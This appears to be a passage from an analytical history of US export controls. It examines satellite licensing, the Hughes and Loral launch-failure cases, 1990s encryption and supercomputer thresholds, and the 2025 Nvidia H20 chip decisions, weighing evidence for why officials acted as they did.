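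In January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites from the sanctions. In October China promised not to export missiles of the M-11's class, and the United States agreed to lift the sanctions. If Clinton had been using satellites as a bargaining chip, he would have had reason to withhold the exemption until China made its promise. The exemption looks more like a response to the manufacturers, although he may also have meant it as a gesture to Beijing.

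### The 1996 transfer to Commerce

In 1990 Bush ordered officials to take goods with civilian uses off the Munitions List unless doing so would seriously endanger national security. A group from several departments identified nine sensitive features of communications satellites, such as resistance to jamming and the ability to pass data directly to another satellite. In October 1992 State gave Commerce control over exports of the satellites with none of these features, about half of the commercial ones, and kept control over the rest.

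Commerce also wanted licensing authority over the satellites that the State Department still controlled. According to GAO, it argued that a satellite built for commercial use was not a munition and that international agreements already treated it as dual-use. Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided in October 1995 to keep the satellites under State's control, but on 12 March 1996 Clinton approved a memo from Samuel Berger, his deputy national security adviser, reversing that decision. The change took effect that November.

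The manufacturers argued for the transfer of satellite licensing from State to Commerce on grounds of competitiveness. They told GAO that Commerce had clear deadlines, that some sanctions applied only to State's list, and that State's duty to notify Congress of large sales could cause delays. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the transfer in his Senate testimony, *Reinsch 9/17 Remarks on Satellite Export Controls* (1998), saying that the policy protected national security and "facilitates our economic well-being".

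The strategic news just before the decision gave Clinton reason to be more cautious. On 15 February 1996 a Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite exploded, so American engineers might soon be discussing rocket design with the Chinese. On 8 March China began firing missiles towards waters near Taiwan's ports, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The manufacturers had pressed for looser controls since at least 1993. But Commerce had claimed jurisdiction over the satellites since before Clinton took office, and GAO reported that State, Defense, Commerce and the intelligence agencies had agreed on a common recommendation. By the timing test, new strategic information probably did not cause the change, but the test cannot show whether Clinton was helping an industry or settling an old dispute in Commerce's favour.

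The analysis test is more informative. Officials had already assessed communications satellites feature by feature and kept half of them under State because they were sensitive. GAO confirmed in January 1997 that those satellites were still sensitive. The administration replied that only procedures would change. According to a statement at a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing, it had promised that licensing decisions would still rest primarily on national security. GAO thought the outcome uncertain because Commerce, unlike State, has to weigh trade interests along with security. By June 1998 GAO was telling Congress that Defense had lost influence over licences since the transfer and that the law no longer required Congress to be told of them.

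GAO's account of the reasons for the transfer includes no estimate of sales lost because of State's licensing. Officials who were mainly worried about European competition would have wanted one, so the competitiveness argument does badly on this test. Commerce's legal argument about what counts as a munition does better because it did not depend on lost sales.

### Three failed launches

Long March rockets carrying American-built satellites exploded in December 1992, January 1995 and February 1996. Hughes had built the first two satellites, and Loral, a New York company, had built the third. The 1996 rocket hit a village and killed at least six people. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the causes, so American engineers had a commercial reason to help the Chinese find out what had gone wrong.

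After the 1995 failure, Hughes engineers met their Chinese counterparts repeatedly over several months. The Pentagon concluded in 1998 that the engineers had shown the Chinese how to correct serious flaws in their calculations of stresses on the rocket and its nose cone. A single Commerce licensing officer had cleared Hughes's written report for release without consulting State or Defense. According to the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, China could apply the lessons to rockets that carry military satellites and may have passed them to its missile programmes. Hughes said that officials had cleared its disclosures about the 1992 failure in advance, but neither the company nor the agencies had kept enough records to prove it.

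After the 1996 failure, a Loral vice president chaired a committee of Western engineers that reviewed China's own investigation of the rocket's guidance system. The committee met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing. It sent the Chinese a draft report before Loral consulted the State Department's licensing officials, and Loral then disclosed this to the government. In a 1998 review, whose conclusions the House Select Committee published, several agencies worried most that China had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, which could make all its rockets and missiles more reliable.

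Specialists disagreed about how much this helped. Air Force and Pentagon analysts judged that it had harmed national security, while CIA analysts saw no proliferation concerns. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said any transfers had improved China's missiles "only incrementally". In May 1999 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported, after a vote of 16 to 1, that it had no evidence of American technology in China's deployed ICBMs. It thought help from other countries had probably mattered more, but still concluded that the American information enabled China to improve its missiles. China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. American advice may have contributed, but Chinese investigators blamed the earlier failures on poor quality control, which China could have improved by itself.

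Both reviews took place before November 1996, so the transfer to Commerce cannot have caused them. But the Hughes case showed how Commerce might handle sensitive information on its own, and Commerce did not give Defense the documents until July 1998. Defense officials who took part in the 1996 decision therefore lacked some of the best evidence about its possible effects.

### The Loral waiver

In February 1998 Loral needed a waiver to export Chinasat-8, a communications satellite that a Chinese state company had bought. The Justice Department had been investigating since the previous September whether Loral and Hughes had broken export laws. Berger, by then national security adviser, told Clinton in a memo that State recommended the waiver and Defense agreed. He also reported a warning from Justice's Criminal Division that a waiver "could have a significant adverse impact on any prosecution".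 Clinton signed the waiver on 18 February.

In April *The New York Times* disclosed the investigation and reported that Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. Senator Arlen Specter later put his donations to the party's national committee at $1.5 million. The Justice Department's campaign finance task force reportedly found no evidence that Schwartz had corruptly influenced Clinton's decision. In the summer of 1998 the task force's chief, Charles LaBella, wrote that the matter "likely did not merit any investigation". He still urged Attorney General Janet Reno to appoint an independent prosecutor because the allegations involved the president, but she refused.

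LaBella's conclusion was about corruption, and donors can gain a hearing without a corrupt deal. But the waiver is weak evidence that the donations influenced Clinton, because presidents of both parties had already issued twelve waivers for satellites from several makers. Suppose, for illustration, that Clinton had a 0.8 chance of approving Chinasat-8 without the donations and a 0.9 chance with them. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so the approval barely changes the probability that the donations influenced him. If the Justice Department's warning should have cut the chance of approval without donations to 0.5, the ratio rises to 1.8, which is still modest.

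Private papers offer better support for the bargaining reading. In March 1998 Gary Samore, who handled nonproliferation on the National Security Council staff, proposed in a secret memo that the United States offer China a blanket waiver for satellites and more launches in return for cooperation on missile exports. In a similar deal in November 2000, China pledged not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and the United States agreed to resume processing satellite licences. In September 2001, after talks failed to settle doubts about whether China was keeping its pledge, the George W. Bush administration imposed sanctions that again blocked satellite exports. The bargaining reading therefore fits 1998 to 2001 well, but it does not explain the 1994 exemption.

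### The Cox report and its critics

In June 1998 the House voted 409 to 10 to create a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved their report unanimously, and a declassified version came out in May 1999. The committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had given China technical information without the required licences, and that the information had made Chinese rockets more reliable and would be useful for future missiles. It also found that China had designed its own device for releasing several satellites from one rocket, which cleared Motorola of a widely reported charge.

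The committee had widened its inquiry to nuclear espionage and China's general aims, and scholars criticised this part most strongly. In *The Cox Committee Report*, published by a Stanford research centre, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) found factual errors, misquoted sources and conclusions that the evidence did not support. For instance, the committee had claimed that China's "Sixteen Character policy" made the whole civilian economy serve the military. The Stanford critics replied that the policy covered only state-owned military factories, which produced about 5% of China's industrial output. They also thought the committee had exaggerated how far American technology had sped up the deployment of a Chinese missile.

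The critics noticed that the committee's argument required China to be both backward enough to have a reason to steal American secrets and advanced enough to be an imminent threat. Snyder found the same combination in arguments for imperial expansion. However, the Stanford group acknowledged that classified evidence might support some of the committee's claims. The group was also connected to the dispute through its editor, Michael May, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratory, because the committee had accused the weapons laboratories of poor security.

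The committee judged that China could have up to 100 ICBMs by 2015, carrying more than 1,000 warheads if it worked aggressively on putting several on each missile. The Pentagon counted 50 to 60 Chinese ICBMs in 2015, and outside experts put China's entire nuclear stockpile at about 260 warheads. China reached about 100 ICBMs only around 2020. The committee had described what China could do, so these numbers do not refute it, but its worst case was a poor guide to the following 15 years.

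Congress acted before the committee had finished. In a defence law that Clinton signed in October 1998, it returned all commercial satellites to the State Department's Munitions List from 15 March 1999 and required monitoring of launches outside allied countries. Clinton said he "strongly opposed" the change. Congress, too, acted before anyone had fully assessed the effects. GAO expected the move to reduce confusion about which department was responsible, though the Commerce Department would still process the applications it already had.

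The administration had meanwhile become more cautious. In February 1999 it refused to let Hughes export a $450 million satellite project to a consortium with ties to the Chinese military. Commerce supported the export, but Defense and State objected. The refusal is some evidence that security could outweigh a large sale, although Congress was watching closely by then.

The companies settled civil charges with the State Department. Lockheed Martin, which had absorbed Martin Marietta, agreed to penalties of $13 million in 2000 over its assessment of a Chinese rocket motor. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002 without admitting or denying the charges, and the Justice Department closed its criminal investigation of Loral and Hughes. In 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled 123 alleged violations for $32 million and acknowledged that helping a launch company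 could aid missile development.

### What the stricter rules cost

Satellite makers soon blamed State's licensing for lost business. In 2001 their trade group, the Satellite Industry Association, compared American and European orders for satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. The American share had fallen from 76% in 1997 to 45% in 2000, or from 19 orders to 13. At their 1997 share, American companies would have won about 22 orders in 2000, nine more than they did.

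No one can confidently blame the rules for the whole decline in those figures. The association measured from the industry's best year, and with fewer than 30 orders a year, each order was worth three or four percentage points of market share. Kan noted that others blamed weak demand, since commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. Weak demand explains falling sales better than a falling share, unless most of the missing customers would have bought American satellites. GAO found in 2001 that State and Commerce took similar times to review licences, which weakens the claim that State was slower.

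Later estimates measured different things. A 2007 study by the Bureau of Industry and Security and an Air Force laboratory found that the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. It attributed an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to State's rules. The bureau's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) drew on a survey of 3,780 organisations, of which 995 had used the export control system for space products. About a third of those 995 reported losing sales because of the controls, and estimated losses totalling $988 million to $2 billion over four years, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year.

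The survey covers many kinds of space products, and its loss estimates came from companies that disliked the rules. The bureau also had a stake in the answer, because it would gain authority if satellites returned to Commerce. The estimates all attribute some losses to the stricter rules, but no one has shown how much of the lost market share the rules caused.

There is better evidence that the rules changed what foreign companies built. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a foreign company needed American permission to re-export a satellite containing even a minor American part on the Munitions List. European companies responded by designing "ITAR-free" satellites without such parts. One large American company told the bureau that a foreign competitor had done this so that its customers could launch on the Long March. The ban kept American-built satellites off Chinese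 rockets, but China could still launch ITAR-free European ones. In the survey, 128 organisations said that the controls had helped create foreign competitors.

### The reform that left China out

Congress did not wait for a risk assessment in 1998, but it later asked for one. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that most commercial communications satellites no longer belonged on the Munitions List. It found that equivalent products were available abroad and that State's controls put American manufacturers at a disadvantage while providing "no noticeable benefit to national security". Much of the licensing work had little purpose. In 2011 Defense reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries and approved 95.7% of them without conditions, while only 0.3% were denied or sent back.

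The departments treated China differently. They thought that American engineers' advice could help a country more than taking apart a satellite, so they recommended that State keep control of launch services and failure analysis, the kind of work that had got Hughes and Loral into trouble. They also recommended a presumption of denial for satellite exports to China, even for a European satellite with a single specially designed American connector.

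In a defence law signed in January 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to decide which department licensed satellite exports, but barred the export of satellites to China or for launch there. In 2014 the administration moved most commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's export control list.

The reform does better on the analysis test than the changes of 1996 and 1998, because a detailed assessment came first and shaped the result. The assessment was not entirely independent, since the administration was already rewriting its export rules when the departments finished it. However, the departments did not give manufacturers everything they might have wanted, such as access to cheap Chinese launches.

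On the prediction test, supporters of the 1998 law expected tighter control of satellites to protect national security. By 2012 the government had concluded that tighter control did not do this for most commercial satellites, and Congress changed the law. Officials still believed engineers could pass on dangerous knowledge while investigating a failed launch, and they kept the monitoring rules for that work.

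## Encryption and supercomputer exports in the 1990s

Software and computer makers pressed the Clinton administration to loosen export controls, arguing that foreign buyers could get the same products elsewhere. The legal term for this is foreign availability. Under the Export Administration Act, as summarized by GAO, it exists when controlled destinations can get a product without restriction from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that the American control no longer achieves its purpose. Outsiders can check much of this, unlike a president's beliefs, by counting products, testing them and asking who has sold what to whom.

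The encryption and supercomputer industries both made a race argument. They said that if American companies could not sell abroad, foreign ones would, and the United States would lose its lead. But the exports also posed a security risk, because strong encryption would stop the National Security Agency (NSA) from reading the foreign communications it intercepted, and fast computers could help Russia and China design weapons.

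### Why 40-bit keys were weak

Encryption scrambles a message with a mathematical procedure and a secret number called the key. An eavesdropper who knows the procedure but not the key can try every possible key until readable text appears. Each extra bit, or binary digit, in the key doubles the number of possible keys and therefore the time this search takes. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many as a 40-bit key.

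In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez of Inria, a French computing institute, broke a message that Netscape's web software had protected with a 40-bit key. He found the key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, after trying a little more than half of the possibilities. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, so trying every 40-bit key would have taken it 15 days, and trying every 56-bit key about 2,750 years.

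A committee under Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, described both attacks in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). At the time, the State Department controlled encryption as a munition. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, mass-market software with 40-bit keys could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could export much stronger products because officials wanted to protect the world's financial system.

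Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread and reduce what they could intercept. They wanted to delay this, and licensing also gave them a detailed look at American products.

The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. People abroad could download Netscape's browser, so the downloadable version had 40-bit keys, while the boxed version for American shops offered 128-bit keys. Most Americans took the download because it was easier to get. Officials justified the controls as necessary for foreign intelligence, but the FBI told the committee in writing that the controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sold at home. The statement gave critics a reason to suspect that officials wanted this result, but it doesn't show that they did.

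### From the Clipper chip to the rules of 2000

In April 1993 the administration proposed the Clipper chip, which was meant to provide strong encryption while still allowing wiretaps. Telephone makers would install the chip, which scrambled calls with an 80-bit key and a secret procedure designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key for every chip and release the halves to investigators with legal authority to listen. Companies objected that foreigners would not buy telephones whose calls American officials could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking investigators' access. Few people outside the government bought Clipper telephones.

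After giving up on the Clipper chip, the Clinton administration still wanted spare keys to be kept. In August 1995 it offered to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if a suitable party held a spare copy of the key. In November 1996, the month the satellite transfer took effect, Clinton issued an executive order moving export control of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe 1998) discusses this change.

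For products on Commerce's list, the law required officials to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, which State had been free to ignore. Clinton's order set that requirement aside for encryption. He determined that exports could harm national security even where such products existed, and that officials could not discuss the question in public or in court without exposing classified information. Officials may have had good secret evidence, but the order kept exporters from testing it.

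According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the Commerce Department let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they filed plans to develop products with "key recovery", a way for someone other than the user to reconstruct the key. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000. That December the administration stopped requiring key recovery plans for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies sell products of any key length to private users in most countries after a single government review. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), Commerce officials said they would still examine products before sale, collect reports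 afterwards and review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

The timing test is little help in explaining why the administration gave way, because so much happened just before it did. Committees in both houses of Congress had approved encryption bills in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, although none became law. In May 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules violated the free speech of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption program. Companies had lobbied throughout, and the 56-bit key had just been publicly broken. The limits that officials kept are better evidence, because they covered sales to foreign governments and armies, which most concerned the NSA.

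### What the surveys could show

The Software Publishers Association claimed that the only effect of the controls was to harm American companies, which were "losing market share" to foreign ones. Defenders of the controls replied that American products dominated the world market and that much foreign traffic still travelled unencrypted.

In late 1994 the national security adviser ordered a study of the market for encryption software, as Vice President Al Gore had promised. Commerce and the NSA finished it in July 1995 and released a declassified version in January 1996. The Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48* includes the press release. The NSA evaluated 28 foreign software products and found some less secure than advertised, and the agencies concluded that American software still dominated. But they also found that customers could not judge a product's real strength and sometimes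 chose a foreign product over an American one that only looked weaker, and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving their products' security. Because the NSA had an interest in defending the controls, these admissions deserve more weight than its criticism of foreign products.

Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted encryption products since 1993 and listed 1,181 worldwide by March 1996. The National Research Council's committee found that the company had brochures for every product on its list but had obtained fewer than one in ten of the products. The brochures alone revealed serious flaws. One British program accepted keys of a single character, and a Danish one limited users to characters that made its 56-bit key much easier to guess. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

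The committee also distinguished separate encryption programs, which foreign companies sold in large numbers, from general-purpose software with encryption built in, such as browsers and word processors. Commerce and the NSA had found no such general-purpose software from any non-American company. Most people use only the encryption that comes with their software, so the controls could slow the spread of encryption even though a determined foreigner could find a strong program. The committee concluded that the controls had delayed the worldwide use of encryption, though it could not tell how much of the delay came from the controls and how much from customers' lack of interest.

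The committee doubted that the controls did much to keep encryption from major powers, which wrote their own. In February 1996 RSA Data Security, an American company, announced that it would help pay Chinese government scientists to develop encryption software that might be stronger than what it could easily export. When an American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss company won the contract. The committee recommended loosening the controls gradually without abolishing them.

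*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University study, updated an earlier count by Trusted Information Systems. The researchers posted requests on specialist mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web for three weeks. They found 805 products from 35 foreign countries, compared with 656 from 29 in December 1997. At least 167 used encryption stronger than the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), and 123 of those used Triple DES, which applies the standard three times.

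Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser rules, paid for part of the work, and two of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. Their sponsors' interest matters little to the count, because the researchers listed the products and their makers, and anyone who doubted the list could order a product and test it. The count is harder to interpret, because a product with ten customers counts as much as one with ten million, and some of the rise may reflect better searching. The researchers expected that the number of American products had risen too.

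They went further on quality than the National Research Council's committee, because Network Associates had bought or downloaded many of the foreign products. They judged the foreign products comparable, on average, with American ones. They also found that foreign companies cited the American rules in their advertising. JCP Computer Services, a British company, called exportable American tools "crippled", and the Estonian company Cybernetica promised long keys and "no backdoors". In January 1999 India's defence research organisation warned a government commission that exported American products were too weak to rely on.

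Brokat, a German company, is the best example of a foreign rival that the controls helped. It broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, according to a committee of outside advisers to the Commerce Department. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the rules had cost American companies sales of banking software as well as encryption.

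In 1997 the US government invited proposals for a new encryption standard to replace its 56-bit one. Ten of the 15 candidates came from abroad, which was further evidence of foreign skill. Hoffman and colleagues quoted the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's 1999 prediction that the winner might well be foreign, and in October 2000 the government chose a Belgian design.

### Forecasts of lost sales

Industry groups' financial estimates were much less reliable. One survey put American companies' known losses from the controls at $160 million in 1993. That year the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk, about 40 to 55 times as much. The Computer Systems Policy Project, also an industry group, forecast that by 2000 the controls would endanger $3 billion to $6 billion in annual sales of encryption products and $30 billion to $60 billion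 in sales of the computers that went with them.

The groups measured different things. The smallest figure covered known losses, while the largest included every computer that a customer might refuse because of its encryption. The National Research Council's committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum.

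The committee also explained why nobody could add up the lost sales. An American company might not bid because it expected to be refused a licence, might bid with 40-bit encryption and lose, or might never be invited to bid. In each case the customer might also have preferred a foreign product for its price. When the lost sale was a word processor with encryption, it is unclear whether to count the value of the encryption or of the whole program.

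The most serious forecast, that the United States would lose its lead in software, did not come true. Microsoft's and Netscape's browsers still dominated the web in 2000, but the administration had loosened the rules by then, so the outcome does not show that the warning was wrong. Foreign companies' successes are also hard to attribute to the American export rules. Check Point, an Israeli company, led the world market for network firewalls with a 23% share in 1997. But Israel had its own encryption controls, and nearly half of Check Point's revenue came from American customers, whom the American rules did not restrict.

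Supporters had pointed to the amount of unencrypted foreign traffic as proof that the controls worked. Later experience weakens this argument. After 2000, American companies could sell strong encryption to almost anyone, yet most web page visits were unencrypted until about 2017. Much of the traffic in the 1990s would have been readable even without the controls.

### The export keys in 2015

The rules did harm long after officials had dropped them. The 1992 agreement limited the keys that scramble messages to 40 bits. It also limited most of the keys that two computers use to agree on a secret at the start of a conversation to 512 bits. These keys need to be longer than message keys because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts against them instead of trying every value.

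Software makers kept the weak options so that new programs could talk to old ones, and many programs still had them in 2015. That March, researchers at Inria and elsewhere disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could make both use a 512-bit export key even though they supported stronger ones. The attacker could then break the key in several hours on rented computers for about $100. The NSA's public website was vulnerable.

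In May another group, including some of the same researchers, disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on encryption keys. Many websites shared the same 512-bit number for this method. After a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute.

Neither disclosure included evidence that criminals had used the attack. Software makers could have removed the old options years earlier, so the export rules were only part of the cause. Still, nobody had considered this risk when weighing the controls in the 1990s.

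### The supercomputer threshold

Officials controlled computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They calculated this score from a computer's design rather than by timing it on a real task. An ordinary personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip, sold in 1998, scored about 408. A company needed a licence to export a machine that scored above a set threshold.

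In 1995 the administration reviewed the threshold, and in January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and other close allies were in tier 1 and needed no licence. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel were among the 50 countries in tier 3, and tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. For tier 3, companies needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, or above 2,000 MTOPS to buyers that were military or might help to spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

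The table shows the main changes for China and Russia, with each threshold as a multiple of that Pentium II.

| Date | Licence needed above | Multiple of a 1998 personal computer |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 MTOPS | 4 |
| January 1996, military buyers | 2,000 MTOPS | 5 |
| January 1996, civilian buyers | 7,000 MTOPS | 17 |
| August 2000, all buyers | 28,000 MTOPS | 69 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 208 |
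| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 465 |

The 1996 change made exporters responsible for deciding whether a buyer was civilian. In the next 21 months American companies sent China 77 computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS, all without licences. Officials and companies told GAO that the industry lacked the information to tell military from civilian buyers in China. The number of licences Commerce approved for such computers worldwide fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330.

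Some of the computers ended up at military or nuclear weapons institutions. An IBM subsidiary illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. It pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems computer reached a military institute in Changsha, China, through a resale, and Sun took it back in 1997. That year Congress passed a law requiring exporters to tell Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials then had ten days to object. They also had to check afterwards that each computer was where it should be, but China did not allow such checks until 1998, and inspectors could not see what a computer was calculating.

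Tier 3 countries, which included China and Russia, bought 220 of the 3,967 fast computers that American companies exported in those 21 months, or 5.5%. Most of the commercial gain therefore came from sales to friendly countries, and officials could have eased the controls on those sales without raising the threshold for tier 3. By the proportion test, loosening the tier 3 rule did little for the American industry's lead and created most of the security risk.

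### The Stanford study

The administration relied heavily on a study that Commerce and Defense had commissioned from Stanford University. In it, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart concluded in November 1995 that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already widely available and "uncontrollable", and that those of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. Officials had also asked them to assess how countries such as China could use fast computers for military purposes. They did not, because the government had not collected the necessary data, and they recommended that it start doing so.

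GAO reported in September 1998 that the study offered no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. The study argued, for example, that a computer could not be controlled once it had been on sale for two years, because owners replaced old machines and manufacturers lost track of them. It claimed that preventing leaks would cost too much but did not estimate the cost. Officials could not explain why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 when the study called even 4,000 uncontrollable.

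No one had assessed the threat either. A former Defense official said his department had not done so because no one had asked it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how other countries could use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, but Commerce had not obtained it. In June 1998, two and a half years after the change, the Energy Department finished a study at the request of a House committee. It concluded that fast computers would have the "greatest potential impact" on China's nuclear programme, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. China had tested much less than the United States or Russia, so it had more to gain from simulation.

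GAO then checked foreign availability under the legal definition. It interviewed manufacturers and officials in Europe and Asia and found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, but two of them had sold nothing to tier 3 countries. A German company had made a few such sales, and Japan and Germany had their own export controls. Officials believed that China's own computers reached about 2,500 MTOPS and that Russia had never built one faster than 2,000. In a companion report, GAO noted that American manufacturers had reported losing no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign rivals.

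Commerce answered that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War idea and that the important question was whether a computer was available anywhere, including from American companies. This was reasonable, since thousands of fast American computers were in friendly countries, and German and British officials told GAO that they did not enforce American rules on resale. But the argument was also circular, because each loosening of controls put more American computers abroad and so strengthened the case for the next. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, another part of the administration, told GAO that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Commerce itself had told Congress that March that effective controls depended on "setting control levels above foreign availability".

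The Defense Department said it had considered the risks in 1995 and that the Stanford study was only one of its sources. GAO reviewed the four sources officials named, including classified briefing slides, and found no analysis of the threat. The National Security Council refused to show GAO the material it had used for the final decision, so an assessment may have existed. If it did, it is odd that the Defense officials who took part did not know of it.

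### The Itanium forecast

Congress also required the president to justify each later increase by explaining which foreign computers were available, how armed forces could use them, and what this would mean for American security. GAO found the January 2001 increase inadequately justified. The next increase came with an unusually clear forecast that outsiders could check.

In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, asked for a higher threshold. It told officials that China was the important long-term market, that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would flood the market in early 2002, and that foreign companies would capture the market if the threshold was not raised. In December the administration told Congress that such servers, which scored close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available, and named ten companies that would make them. The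 president raised the threshold in January 2002.

GAO contacted the ten companies and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, made such a server. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Unisys's director of government affairs co-chaired the coalition that had asked for the change. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability. Its officials said that the industry had already made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources for a formal study. The market was small. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for China. According to the Defense Department, Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year.

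Commerce denied that the coalition's letter was the only reason for the review. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, wanted to abolish the limits on computers. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but said the conclusion was right, because a country could connect many ordinary computers into a "cluster" and get similar power. GAO had itself written in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective for this reason. Defense Department officials disagreed among themselves about how well clusters worked.

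### Comparing the two claims

The encryption companies and the computer makers both stood to profit from their claims, but they offered different kinds of evidence. The encryption companies could point to products already on sale, which officials could test. The computer makers made a prediction in 2001 that nobody could verify at the time, but officials could have asked the ten companies about their plans, as GAO did.

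The government did better on the analysis test for encryption than for computers. The NSA tested foreign encryption products and helped write a study that partly supported the other side. Yet the administration was slow to act on the study, keeping the tightest limits for another year and pursuing key recovery until 1998. Officials held to this position against a powerful industry and many members of Congress, which passes the cost test and suggests that they sincerely feared losing intelligence. On computers, officials who agreed with the industry gave up nothing. They also had six years after the Stanford study to carry out the threat assessment it recommended, and the Defense Department had still not finished the ones Congress had ordered. This fits convenient belief, because people who already agree with a conclusion have little reason to examine it. It is weaker evidence of cover, since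 the Stanford study openly stated its limits.

The prediction test applies to the Itanium forecast, which failed within months without changing Commerce's position. Commerce told GAO that the market "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated" and emphasised clusters instead. Officials using the forecast as a pretext might also have switched arguments, but Stanford researchers had already made the argument about clusters in 1995.

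Officials were also largely right that controls on whole computers would not keep supercomputing power from China. By 2004 clusters made up more than half of the world's 500 fastest computers. In 2010 the fastest was China's Tianhe-1A, which a military university in Changsha built by connecting thousands of American chips from Intel and Nvidia. Because the chips were American, the machine did not show that China could have got the same power from anyone else.

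## AI chip sales to China, 2025 to 2026

China built Tianhe-1A with chips it could buy freely. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker ones for the Chinese market. By early 2025 its main product there was the H20. Trump inherited these controls, along with a rule issued in the Biden administration's last days that would have limited chip shipments to much of the rest of the world, partly to stop China getting the chips through other countries.

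### The H20, banned and released

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20 chips in China because, it said, they might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. Trump also raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 125% on 9 April, so the control could have been a security measure, a move in the trade war or both.

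In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. The licence requirement stayed in place. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, calls the change a quiet reversal. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also linked the chip's release to talks over rare earths, whose export China had restricted in April. Bessent had told senators in June that the administration was not trading chips for rare earths.

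The July statements by Lutnick and Bessent are good evidence that the government exchanged a security control for minerals. Officials had little reason to invent such an exchange, since admitting it raises doubts about how much the control mattered to security. The statements are not conclusive, because the officials may have been presenting a concession to Nvidia as part of a deal with Beijing.

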